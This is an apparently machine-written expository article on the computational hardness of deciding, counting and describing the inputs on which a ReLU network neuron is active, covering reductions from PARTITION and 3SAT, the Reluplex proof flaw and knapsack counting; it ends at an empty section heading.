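# The computational hardness of finding every input on which a neural network component is active

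## What would it mean to know every input on which a component is active?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, whose numerical settings are learned from data. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those units do. A common method is to run a large sample of inputs through the network, note which ones make a unit produce a high value, and look for what those inputs have in common. The resulting description fits the inputs in the sample, but it may not fit the rest. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives fairly precise answers about what it would take to find out.

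The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the ideal case as a neuron whose value is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and which shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when somebody manipulates it. The words "whenever" and "otherwise" cover every possible input, and nobody has tried them all. The survey also reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that humans would see as unrelated. Researchers who test such a neuron on a sample containing only one of those concepts will give it a neat but wrong label.

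### Neurons, layers and active sets

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The total is its pre-activation. The neuron outputs a nonlinear function of this total. Most of the theory concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so a positive pre-activation z stays unchanged and anything else becomes zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the network's input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it.

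A neuron is active on an input when its pre-activation is greater than zero, the convention used in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021). Any other threshold works the same way, since subtracting it from the bias moves it to zero. The original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used ReLU neurons. Newer models such as Llama 3 use gated variants, for which a researcher has to specify which quantity and threshold "active" refers to.

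Besides individual neurons, a component can be a learned feature or a group of neurons. Learned features are, in practice, mostly directions in the space of a layer's values. For a direction, the weighted sum of the layer's values along it serves as the pre-activation. A group of neurons also needs a rule for when it counts as active, such as when all its members are active.

The domain is the set of inputs a question covers. A component's active set is the set of inputs in the domain on which the component is active. An exhaustive characterisation is a description of the active set that is correct on every input in the domain.

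A very small network is enough to show most of what can happen. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so the domain is the unit square. Two first-layer neurons compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),

and a second-layer neuron v has pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1/2.

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive at a time, and their sum is |x1 − x2|, so v is active exactly where |x1 − x2| > 1/2. In the square, these inputs form two triangles, one in the corner at (1, 0) and one in the corner at (0, 1), with a band around the diagonal separating them. Each triangle has legs of length 1/2 and area 1/8, so their total area is 1/4.

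The first-layer neuron h1, by contrast, is active where x1 > x2. This region is a half-space, meaning one side of a straight line or, in more dimensions, of a flat hyperplane. Every first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight has an active set of this form, restricted to the domain, and its weights and bias describe that set completely. The active set of v cannot be a half-space, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, and a half-space that contains two points contains everything on the line between them. A researcher who sampled only inputs with x1 > x2 would conclude that v detects when x1 is much larger than x2. That label would fit every sample but miss half of the active set.

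The two triangles are examples of activation regions. An activation region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern, which is the list of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that once the pattern is fixed, every pre-activation in the network is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant), so each region is a flat-sided piece of the input space. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order h1, h2, v, the small network has eight conceivable patterns, of which five occur: 100, 101, 010, 011 and, on the diagonal line, 000. The active set of v is the union of regions 101 and 011.

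The active set of any neuron in a ReLU network is likewise a finite union of flat-sided pieces, but there may be many pieces. A network with s ReLU neurons has 2^s conceivable activation patterns, and it is not obvious from the weights which ones occur. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with six hidden neurons in which seven of the 64 patterns occur.

### Deciding, counting and describing

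Checking whether a component is active on a single input takes one forward pass, which in a plain layered network requires about one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the small network, the input (0.9, 0.2) gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0, so v has pre-activation 0.2 and is active. Knowing the whole active set could mean any of three things, each more demanding than checking one input.

1. Deciding whether the active set is empty. For v it is not, and the input (1, 0) proves it.
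2. Counting the active inputs, or measuring them where the domain is continuous. For v the measure is 1/4 of the square. If the domain is only the four corners, v is active on two of them.
3. Describing the active set in a form that lets somebody predict the neuron's behaviour without running the network. For v, "|x1 − x2| > 1/2" does it.

Counting the inputs on which a component is active also settles whether any exist, since the count is zero only if there are none. Measuring the set of these inputs is slightly less informative, because a set such as a line segment has zero area without being empty. Describing the set is harder to define as a task. The network's weights already describe every active set exactly, but not in a useful way, so the task is meaningful only if the form of the description is restricted, for example to a short formula or to terms that a person can follow.

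Engineers already care about the decision task because it lets them shrink a network before verifying it. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) defines a ReLU neuron as deactivated with respect to an input space when its pre-activation is at most zero on every input in that space. Such a neuron can be deleted without changing the network's output on those inputs. Deleting these neurons first speeds up verification, which is the broader problem of deciding whether any input in a given set leads to an output in a given set.

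Whether any valid input activates a neuron depends on the earlier layers and the range of valid inputs, as well as on the neuron's own weights. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) points out that a neuron with nonzero weights always divides the space of its own layer's inputs into an active and an inactive half, but the valid inputs to the network may all fall in one half. Suppose the small network had another second-layer neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 3/2. Many pairs (h1, h2) would activate it, such as (1, 1), but with only two layers we can see by inspection that no input in the unit square produces such a pair, because |x1 − x2| never exceeds 1 there. The neuron's active set is therefore empty. If x1 and x2 could be as large as 2, the input (2, 0) would activate it.

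### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the instance. Here the instance is a network and a domain, and its size is the number of bits needed to write them down. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in time bounded by a polynomial in that size, such as its cube.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates, meaning evidence that one can check in polynomial time. "Is this neuron active on some bit string of length n?" is in NP because the bit string itself is a certificate, which one can check with a forward pass. A real-valued input is not obviously a short certificate, because a real number may take any number of digits to write. Sälzer and Lange point out that an early proof overlooked this, and they use the activation pattern as the certificate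 instead. The conditions for a given pattern to occur are all linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them, so the hard part is finding the right pattern. For v and the pattern 101, the conditions amount to x1 − x2 > 1/2 inside the square.

The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short certificates. "Is this neuron inactive on every input?" is in coNP because one activating input refutes it, while nothing comparably short seems to establish it. Verification, which usually means checking that all inputs from one set give outputs in another, also has short certificates for no-answers. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) describes it as coNP-hard. An algorithm for a problem also solves the version with yes and no swapped, since one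 can flip its answer, and authors often write "NP-hard" for either version. Zhong and colleagues do so when they state that checking whether a neuron is always active or never active is NP-hard.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems: how many certificates are there? The standard pair of examples comes from logic. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula is the typical NP problem, and counting the assignments that satisfy it is the typical #P problem. Counting is at least as hard as deciding and probably much harder.

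The class Σ2p is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and coNP. It contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could also get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. These problems typically have the form "is there an A such that for every B ...", and searches for short explanations often have this form too. For example, consider v on the four corners, at the input (1, 0). No single input bit guarantees that v is active. Fixing x1 = 1 is not enough, because v is inactive at (1, 1), and fixing x2 = 0 is not enough, because v is inactive at (0, 0). Both bits must be fixed. In a large network, one has to search over sets of bits and test each set against every setting of the other bits.

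*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) determines how hard it is to answer four such questions on bit-string inputs, both for a single neuron applied directly to the input and for the output neuron of a ReLU network with hidden layers. In the table, "complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

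| Question | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most k bits of a given input change whether the neuron is active? | P | NP-complete |
| Does a given choice of fixed bits guarantee the neuron's state on this input? | P | coNP-complete |
| Do at most k fixed bits exist that guarantee it? | P | Σ2p-complete |
| With some bits fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest activate the neuron? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

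The bottom row is surprising because exact counting is as hard for a single neuron as for a whole network, even though deciding whether any bit string activates the neuron is trivial. The neuron's active set is a half-space, and setting the bits with positive weights to 1 and the others to 0 gives the largest possible pre-activation, so checking that one input is enough.

### Reductions and worst cases

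Proofs of hardness work by reduction. To show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A, one gives a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then be a fast algorithm for A. If every problem in NP reduces to B, then B is NP-hard, and it is enough to reduce one problem already known to be NP-hard. (A looser kind, the Cook reduction, lets the procedure call the solver for B several times and do as it likes with the answers, including flip them.)

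*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) contains a Cook reduction for precisely the emptiness question. It starts from PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, and shows that deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer outputs 0 on every bit string is NP-hard. With biases allowed, the idea needs only two hidden neurons, wired much like h1 and h2. Let the numbers be a1, ..., an with total 2S, let each bit xi say whether ai goes into the left-hand group, and let s = a1x1 + ... + anxn be that group's sum. Define a neuron u with pre-activation

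1/2 − ReLU(s − S) − ReLU(S − s) = 1/2 − |s − S|.

When the input is a bit string, s is a whole number, so u is active exactly when s = S, meaning that the two groups have equal sums. For the list 3, 1, 2, 2, the input (1, 1, 0, 0) activates u because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. For the list 5, 1, 2, the target is 4, but no selection adds up to 4, so u is never active. A fast, always correct test for whether a neuron is ever active would therefore let us solve PARTITION quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

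Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for this problem fails on some networks, but those networks may be rare or unlike any that training produces. The result also doesn't apply to a single network with a fixed domain, where the answer is a yes or no that somebody may yet find. After stating their NP-hardness theorem, Zhong and colleagues used a fast method to compute guaranteed but loose bounds on each pre-activation. With these bounds they proved so many neurons always on or always off that the reduced benchmark networks had, on average, 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the originals. Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case focus among the limitations of their analysis and suggest looking for parameters that better track the difficulty met in practice, an approach known as parameterised complexity.

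### The domain changes the question

The difficulty also depends on the domain, as the neuron u shows. If the inputs are all real vectors with entries between 0 and 1, instead of bit strings, then some input activates u whatever the list of numbers, because setting each xi to 1/2 makes s equal S. The hard question becomes trivial, although the network hasn't changed. Proving hardness over real inputs therefore requires a way to rule out the values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange do this with a small one-input network that computes max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They use it to carry 3SAT, a standard logic problem, over to real-valued networks.

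All three tasks are easy on a finite list of inputs, because one can run a forward pass on each input and record which ones activate the neuron. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on pruning networks, defines a neuron as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and as dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays inactive. This definition is sensible for pruning, but it is much weaker than "never active", since a dead neuron can still be active on an input outside the training set.

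For language models, the natural domain is sequences of tokens, the words and word-pieces that such models take as input. A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at each position in the sequence, so we have to specify a position, for example the last. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of length 100. If the length has no limit, even whether any sequence produces a chosen output value can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves the problem, however long it runs. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved this for a class of idealised transformer encoders, whose attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. The result applies equally to whether any sequence brings the output above a chosen threshold.

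A cap on the length makes the problem decidable, because one can in principle try every sequence. How hard the problem is then depends on how the cap is written. If the cap is written as a row of n marks, the instance is at least as long as the sequences, and the problem is NP-complete for the idealised class. In binary, a cap of a million takes only 20 digits, so the sequences can be exponentially longer than the instance. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME, the analogue of NP in which certificates and the time to check them may be exponentially large. Even without a cap, the problem is decidable if arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, though Sälzer and colleagues show that it stays NEXPTIME-hard when the encoding of positions is arbitrary. Real language models have both a maximum input length and finite precision, so the obstacle for them is the number of sequences, not undecidability.

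## How hard is it to decide whether a component is ever active?

For a ReLU network, deciding whether any input activates a given neuron is NP-complete. This holds even when the neuron sits directly above a single hidden layer and the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1. The reduction from PARTITION covered only bit strings and relied on large whole numbers, since PARTITION has a fast algorithm when the numbers are small. A reduction from 3SAT works for real inputs and doesn't need large numbers.

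The form of verification called reachability is a slightly more general problem. It involves deciding whether any input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. A question about a neuron deep inside a network takes this form if we remove everything above the neuron, make its pre-activation the output, and require that output to be greater than zero. The same method works for a learned direction, with the weighted sum along it as the output. For a group whose members must all be active, several outputs must exceed zero at once.

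Deciding whether a component is ever active is a special case of reachability, so any algorithm for reachability also solves it. The hardness of reachability doesn't automatically carry over, because a special case can be easier than the general problem.

### Why the certificate is the activation pattern

An input that activates a neuron is the obvious evidence that the neuron is active somewhere in a box of real inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) relied on this kind of evidence in claiming that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Its argument was that one can guess an input, run it through the network and check the result. This works for bit strings, but for real numbers it has the gap mentioned earlier, because it doesn't limit how many digits the input needs.

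An activating input can need many digits even when the network has only one input variable. For example, a neuron with pre-activation 1 − 1000·|3x − 1|, where two ReLUs compute the absolute value, is active only when x is less than 1/3000 away from 1/3. No number with three decimal places is close enough, since 0.333 gives a pre-activation of exactly 0, but 0.3333 gives 0.9. If the weight is a million instead of a thousand, the input needs seven decimal places. Writing the input as the fraction 1/3 avoids the problem here, but it is far from obvious that a deep network with an activating input must have a short one. Sälzer and Lange add that guessing real numbers isn't even an effective procedure without some bound on their length.

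They instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit for each ReLU neuron below the neuron in question. Fixing these bits gives a linear program, which is a set of linear inequalities and a linear quantity to maximise. Its variables are the network's inputs and the output of each neuron. If a neuron's bit is on, its pre-activation must be at least zero and its output must equal its pre-activation. If the bit is off, the pre-activation must be at most zero and the output must be zero. A pre-activation of exactly zero is allowed with either bit, which is harmless because the output is zero in both cases. The program also includes the inequalities that define the domain, and the quantity to maximise is the pre-activation of the neuron in question.

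If the linear program for a guessed activation pattern has a positive maximum, its solution contains an input that activates the neuron. Conversely, if some input activates the neuron, the linear program for that input's activation pattern has a positive maximum. The program is about as large as the network, so checking a guessed pattern takes polynomial time, and the problem is therefore in NP.

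In the small network from earlier, two ReLU neurons, h1 and h2, feed a neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1/2, so there are four on/off patterns to try. With h1 on and h2 off, the program maximises x1 − x2 − 1/2 over the part of the square where x1 ≥ x2, and the maximum is 1/2, at the corner (1, 0). With the roles swapped, the maximum is also 1/2, at (0, 1). If both are on or both are off, the inequalities require x1 = x2, and the maximum is −1/2. Either mixed pattern is therefore a valid certificate that the neuron is active on some input.

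The proof also gives a crude exact algorithm, which solves one linear program for each of the 2^s on/off patterns of s ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues worked with aircraft-control networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, which would require about 2 × 10^90 linear programs.

Katz and colleagues were right to use the input as the certificate, but they did not show that it can be kept short. Sälzer and Lange (2022) give that argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of their 2021 paper. Once the activation pattern is fixed, finding an activating input becomes a linear program with rational coefficients. It is a standard fact that if such a program has an optimal solution, it has one that takes only polynomially many digits to write. So whenever an activating input exists, a short one exists too.

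The 2022 paper also extends the proof to every piecewise linear activation function, with a certificate that specifies the linear piece each neuron uses. The proof does not cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, which have no such pieces. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents a proof that deciding general logical statements about networks with these functions (plus ReLU and a logarithmic variant of it) is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. Nobody knows whether any algorithm solves that problem. "Some input activates this neuron" is among the simplest of these logical statements, so deciding it may well be easier than the general case.

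### The flaw in the original hardness proof

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, a program for verifying ReLU networks, on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They used the hardness proof, which is in an appendix, mainly to explain why nobody should expect such a program to be fast in the worst case.

The proof starts from 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each consisting of three literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

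1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

A clause's value is 0 when all three literals are 0, and 1 when at least one is 1. The ReLU caps the value at 1, so a clause with two or three true literals can't make up for a false clause. The network then adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

On bit strings this is a complete reduction. On real inputs, the values between 0 and 1 again cause trouble, and linear inequalities can't exclude them, because any set they define that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network, or gadget, for each variable. With ε a very small number, it computes

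ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to hold only when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. But for an x in the middle both ReLUs are off, the gadget outputs 0, and 0 is an allowed value. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as a counterexample and point out that in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes.

As written, the reduction turns every formula into a yes-instance, including the unsatisfiable ones. If every variable is 1/2, then every literal, negated or not, is also 1/2. The literals in each clause sum to 3/2 and each clause scores exactly 1, so the total equals the required value for any formula.

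Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with the gadget described earlier, which outputs zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the gadget slightly differently in the extended journal version, *Reluplex* (2022). According to Sälzer and Lange, that version still lacks the missing step in the argument for membership in NP. They did not doubt the theorem itself, but they found a similar fault in an independent hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign function. That proof treated all negative numbers as interchangeable, although adding 2 to −3 gives a negative number and adding 2 to −1 gives a positive one.

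### A reduction with one hidden layer

The repaired reduction uses several layers and several outputs. Sälzer and Lange then compressed it into a network with one hidden layer and one output, on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1. Two abbreviations help to describe it. For each variable, let

p_i = 1/2 − |x_i − 1/2|,

which is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. For each clause, let s_j be the sum of its literal values, meaning x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one. With n variables, their network computes

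n/2 − Σ p_i − Σ ReLU(1 − s_j),

and the question is whether the output can equal n/2. It can do so only if every subtracted term is zero. All the p_i are zero only at a corner of the box, where each input is a bit, and the clause terms are then zero only if every clause has a true literal.

Their condition asks for one exact output value, which the network attains only at isolated points. An active neuron has to exceed a threshold instead. A change of constants bridges the gap, and the following neuron is an illustration in the line of their proof. Let v now stand for a neuron with pre-activation

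1/2 − 2·Σ ReLU(1 − 2s_j) − 4·Σ p_i.

We can assume that the literals in each clause involve different variables, because we can drop any repeated literal and delete any clause that contains both a variable and its negation (such a clause is always true).

One hidden layer is enough to build v. Since |x_i − 1/2| = ReLU(x_i − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x_i), each p_i needs two hidden neurons. Each clause needs one, so a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m. The neuron v has weight 4 on the variable neurons, weight −2 on the clause neurons, and bias 1/2 − 2n. A program can construct this network in a single pass over the formula.

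To see where v is active, we take any input x in the box and round each x_i to the nearer bit, choosing either if x_i is 1/2. The result is a corner b, which is also an assignment of true and false to the variables. Each x_i differs from b_i by p_i, and we write P for the sum of all the p_i.

Suppose first that b makes some clause j false. Every literal in the clause is 0 at b, so at x the literal on x_i has the value p_i. The sum s_j therefore consists of at most three of the p_i and is no larger than P. The hidden neuron for this clause then outputs at least 1 − 2P, and the pre-activation of v is at most

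1/2 − 2(1 − 2P) − 4P = −3/2.

The terms in P cancel, so v is inactive by a wide margin on every input that rounds to b, near or far.

Now suppose b makes every clause true. The clause terms can only lower the pre-activation, so it is at most 1/2 − 4P, and v is inactive whenever P is 1/8 or more. If P is below 1/8, each clause has a literal that is 1 at b and whose value has changed by less than 1/8, so s_j is greater than 7/8. Then 1 − 2s_j is negative, every clause neuron is off, and the pre-activation of v is exactly 1/2 − 4P, which is positive.

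The active set of v therefore consists of one small piece at each satisfying corner b, containing the inputs x for which the sum of |x_i − b_i| over all the variables is less than 1/8. Each piece is a simplex, which is a triangle for two variables and a tetrahedron for three. The pieces don't overlap, and they all have the same volume. Since v is active on some input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, a fast, always correct test for whether v is ever active would decide 3SAT.

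The factor 2 inside ReLU(1 − 2s_j) keeps the shape of the active pieces simple. In Sälzer and Lange's version, the clause term can stay slightly above zero near a satisfying corner, which is harmless for their exact target but would complicate the shape of the active pieces here.

### The construction on a small formula

Take the formula "(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)", which is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. Here s_1 = x1 + x2 and s_2 = 2 − x1 − x2, so v has pre-activation

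1/2 − 2·ReLU(1 − 2x1 − 2x2) − 2·ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 3) − 4(p1 + p2).

| Input (x1, x2) | Sum of the two clause neurons | p1 + p2 | Pre-activation of v | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | no |
| (0.95, 0.02) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | no |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.5 | no |
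| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | −3.5 | no |

The last row shows the input on which the original gadget failed. The clause neurons still don't exclude it, but the p terms now do. The active set is two triangles with legs of length 1/8, in the same corners as the larger triangles of the earlier small network.

If we add the clauses "(x1 or not x2)" and "(not x1 or x2)", each of the four corners makes some clause false. The pre-activation is then at most −3/2 on the whole square, and v is never active. With two variables one can see this by checking four corners. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 corners, and nobody knows a method that avoids an exponential search in every case. (Formulas with only two literals per clause, like this one, do have a fast algorithm. The hardness needs clauses with three.)

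Uniform random sampling is a poor way to find an input that activates v, even when the formula is easy to satisfy. With 20 variables, each simplex fills less than 10^-36 of the box, so even if all 2^20 corners satisfied the formula, a random input would activate v with probability less than 10^-30.

### How little the hardness depends on

Without any ReLUs, the question is a single linear program, as Bollig notes, so it is always easy to answer for first-layer neurons. It can become hard with just one hidden layer.

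Unlike the PARTITION reduction, the 3SAT construction does not rely on large numbers. Its hidden neurons have weights of size at most 2 and biases between −5 and 1, and the bias of v grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

Sälzer and Lange show that reachability in general is NP-hard even under tighter restrictions. If the network may have more layers, the problem stays NP-hard when every neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weight. It also stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of three values, consisting of zero, any one negative rational number and any one positive rational number. Some of their networks contain neurons that pass on their pre-activation unchanged, but a pair of ReLUs can replace each of these, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). They remark that practical networks easily meet such requirements, but a trained network that meets them is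 not necessarily a hard instance.

The construction depends on the box. If some variable appears only without negation, making it very large activates v even when the formula has no satisfying assignment, because p_i is negative outside the box and the term −4p_i then grows without limit. Froese and colleagues use a different reduction to prove hardness for one hidden layer and a single output over every input set that contains an open set, meaning a solid ball, however small. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the domain having sharp corners. In a network without biases, the domain can stop mattering because doubling or halving the input doubles or halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to zero.

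The problem is also hard without borderline cases. The largest pre-activation that v reaches on the box is 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −3/2 if it is not. Even an algorithm that only estimated this maximum, with an error always below 1, would decide 3SAT. The hardness therefore does not depend on rounding errors or on whether "active" means "greater than zero" or "at least zero".

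### Certifying that a neuron is never active

The neuron v is never active exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Certifying that a neuron is never active is therefore coNP-hard, and it is coNP-complete because a single activation pattern is enough to refute the claim. Labels for neurons often include such claims. For example, "active only when x1 is greater than x2" implies that the neuron is never active on the rest of the domain, and a researcher who wants to be certain of the label must certify this.

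A verifier can prove that a neuron is sometimes active by giving an input that activates it. To prove that a neuron is never active, Reluplex builds a tree of cases. Wherever it can't resolve a ReLU neuron directly, it splits the problem into one branch where that neuron is on and one where it is off. If every branch ends in linear constraints that no input satisfies, the tree proves that the neuron being checked is never active. Each branch is quick to check, but there may be exponentially many. Another form of proof might be shorter in many cases, but if every never-active neuron had a proof of polynomial length that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

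Unless P = NP, no verifier can answer correctly on every network in polynomial time, so existing methods give up either guaranteed speed or a guaranteed answer. Reluplex, run with a suitable strategy, always finishes and, rounding errors aside, answers correctly, but it has no useful guarantee on how long it takes. Zhong and colleagues computed fast bounds that never lead to a neuron being wrongly labeled inactive, but they leave some neurons undecided. Running the network on samples is fast and can find an activating input, but no number of samples from a continuous domain can prove by itself that a component is never active.

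Even if no polynomial-time algorithm exists, the problem might still be solvable in time that grows far more slowly than 2^s, where s is the number of ReLU neurons below the neuron in question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, rules out many of these running times. In its standard form for formulas with n variables and m clauses, it implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^o(n + m), where the "o" means that the exponent grows more slowly than n + m. The construction above has 2n + m hidden neurons, so under this hypothesis no algorithm decides whether a neuron is ever active in time 2^o(s). Froese and colleagues derive a similar bound for deciding whether a ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs.

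In the worst case, an algorithm can thus improve on trying all 2^s patterns only by lowering the base of the exponential. A lower base can still greatly reduce the work. For 300 neurons, 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, while 1.1^300 is under 3 × 10^12, and a large cluster of computers could solve that many linear programs.

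## How hard is it to count or measure the inputs that activate a component?

Counting exactly how many bit strings activate a single neuron is #P-complete, which follows from the hardness of counting the solutions to a knapsack problem. Computing the exact volume of the active set within a box of real inputs is also #P-hard. Estimates can take much less computation, depending on whether the error must be small relative to the whole domain or to the active set.

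### One neuron and the knapsack problem

A first-layer neuron with four input bits, weights 3, 5, 6 and 7, and bias −12 is active when the weights of the bits set to 1 add up to more than 12. With every bit at 1 the total is 21, so the neuron is sometimes active. We can count its active inputs by looking at the bits set to 0. The total has to stay at 13 or more, so the weights of those bits can add up to at most 8. Six selections meet this limit: no weights, any single weight, and 3 together with 5. The neuron is therefore active on 6 of the 16 inputs.

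Counting the bit strings that activate a first-layer neuron is an instance of #Knapsack, the problem of counting how many selections from a list of weighted items fit in a bag with a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that every such neuron can be converted into a knapsack problem by multiplying out any fractions and swapping 0 and 1 for inputs where needed. Every knapsack problem can also be converted into a neuron.

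The proof that #Knapsack is hard starts from the related problem of counting the selections whose total equals a given target. That number is the difference between two knapsack counts. In the example, changing the bias to −11 gives a neuron that is active on seven inputs instead of six, so exactly one selection, 5 and 7, adds up to 12. Deciding whether any selection hits a target is already NP-hard, since PARTITION is a special case. So a fast exact counter for single neurons could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, even though it is trivial to decide whether a single neuron is ever active.

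The hardness depends on large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can add them one at a time to a table of how many selections fit within each possible limit. Each selection either leaves out the newest weight or includes it, so each new entry is the sum of two old ones. In the example, five selections from 3, 5 and 6 fit within 8, and one fits within 8 − 7 = 1, which leaves room for the 7, giving the six found above. For n weights and a limit of C, this takes about nC additions, or at most about 2.5 million for a neuron with 100 inputs and 8-bit weights. Barceló and colleagues show that counting for ReLU networks with hidden layers stays #P-complete even when the weights are small.

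### Approximate counts for one neuron

For a single neuron with large weights, fast algorithms can still approximate the count to within any chosen relative error, such as 1%. An early method from 1993 used a random walk over the selections of items that fit in the knapsack. According to *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (2026), its running time grew roughly as 2^√n, with extra logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) credits Morris and Sinclair, and Dyer, with the first polynomial-time methods.

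Dyer's method combines the table with sampling. It scales the weights and rounds them down so that the limit becomes about n², which is small enough for the table. Every selection that fits the original limit still fits after rounding, but so do some that exceed it. The rounded problem has at most n + 1 times as many solutions as the original. The method then draws random selections from the table, checks what fraction of them fit the original limit, and multiplies that fraction by the number of solutions to the rounded problem. Since the true fraction is never below 1/(n + 1), a moderate number of draws is enough for a good estimate.

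*A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010), by Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda, showed that randomness is unnecessary. Its algorithm stores the smallest limit that allows a given number of selections, instead of the number of selections for each limit. That number can be as large as 2^n, but the table only needs entries for numbers spaced by a factor slightly above 1, and there are only polynomially many of those. *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack* (2018), by Gawrychowski, Markin and Weimann, reduced the running time to about n^2.5/ε^1.5 for relative error ε, and the 2026 paper reduced it to about n^2.4/ε^1.4. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs and a 1% error, the latest bound is roughly 10^10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 10^301 possible combinations of input values.

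### Volumes over real inputs

If the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, the natural measure of a first-layer neuron's active set is its volume, which is the probability that a uniformly random input activates the neuron. There is an exact formula for it. For positive weights w1, ..., wn and a threshold t, the volume of the inactive part of the box is

1/(n! · w1 · ... · wn) · Σ (−1)^|S| · (t − w(S))^n.

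The sum runs over every set S of weights whose total w(S) is at most t, where |S| is the number of weights in S. For the weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 with t = 12, there are ten such sets, one for each inactive bit string. The sum is 10,207 and the divisor is 24 · 630 = 15,120, so the inactive volume is about 0.675. The neuron is active on 32.5% of the box, compared with 37.5% of the bit strings.

The formula can have exponentially many terms. This is probably unavoidable, because Dyer and Frieze showed in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a box cut by a single hyperplane is #P-hard. The formula shows how exact volumes can be used to solve #Knapsack. As t moves between two neighbouring whole numbers, the same sets contribute, so the volume is a polynomial in t, and n + 1 measurements determine it. Its leading coefficient, multiplied by the formula's divisor, is the number of contributing sets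 of even size minus the number of odd size. Adding the same large number to every weight makes larger sets enter the sum at larger values of t than smaller sets do, so one can find the count for each size and add the counts.

As with bit strings, approximation is feasible. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan later found a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the volume of any convex set to within a chosen relative error. A first-layer neuron's active set is convex. Each activation region in a deeper network is also convex, but the number of regions is the obstacle to measuring a deeper neuron's active set.

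### Neurons above a hidden layer

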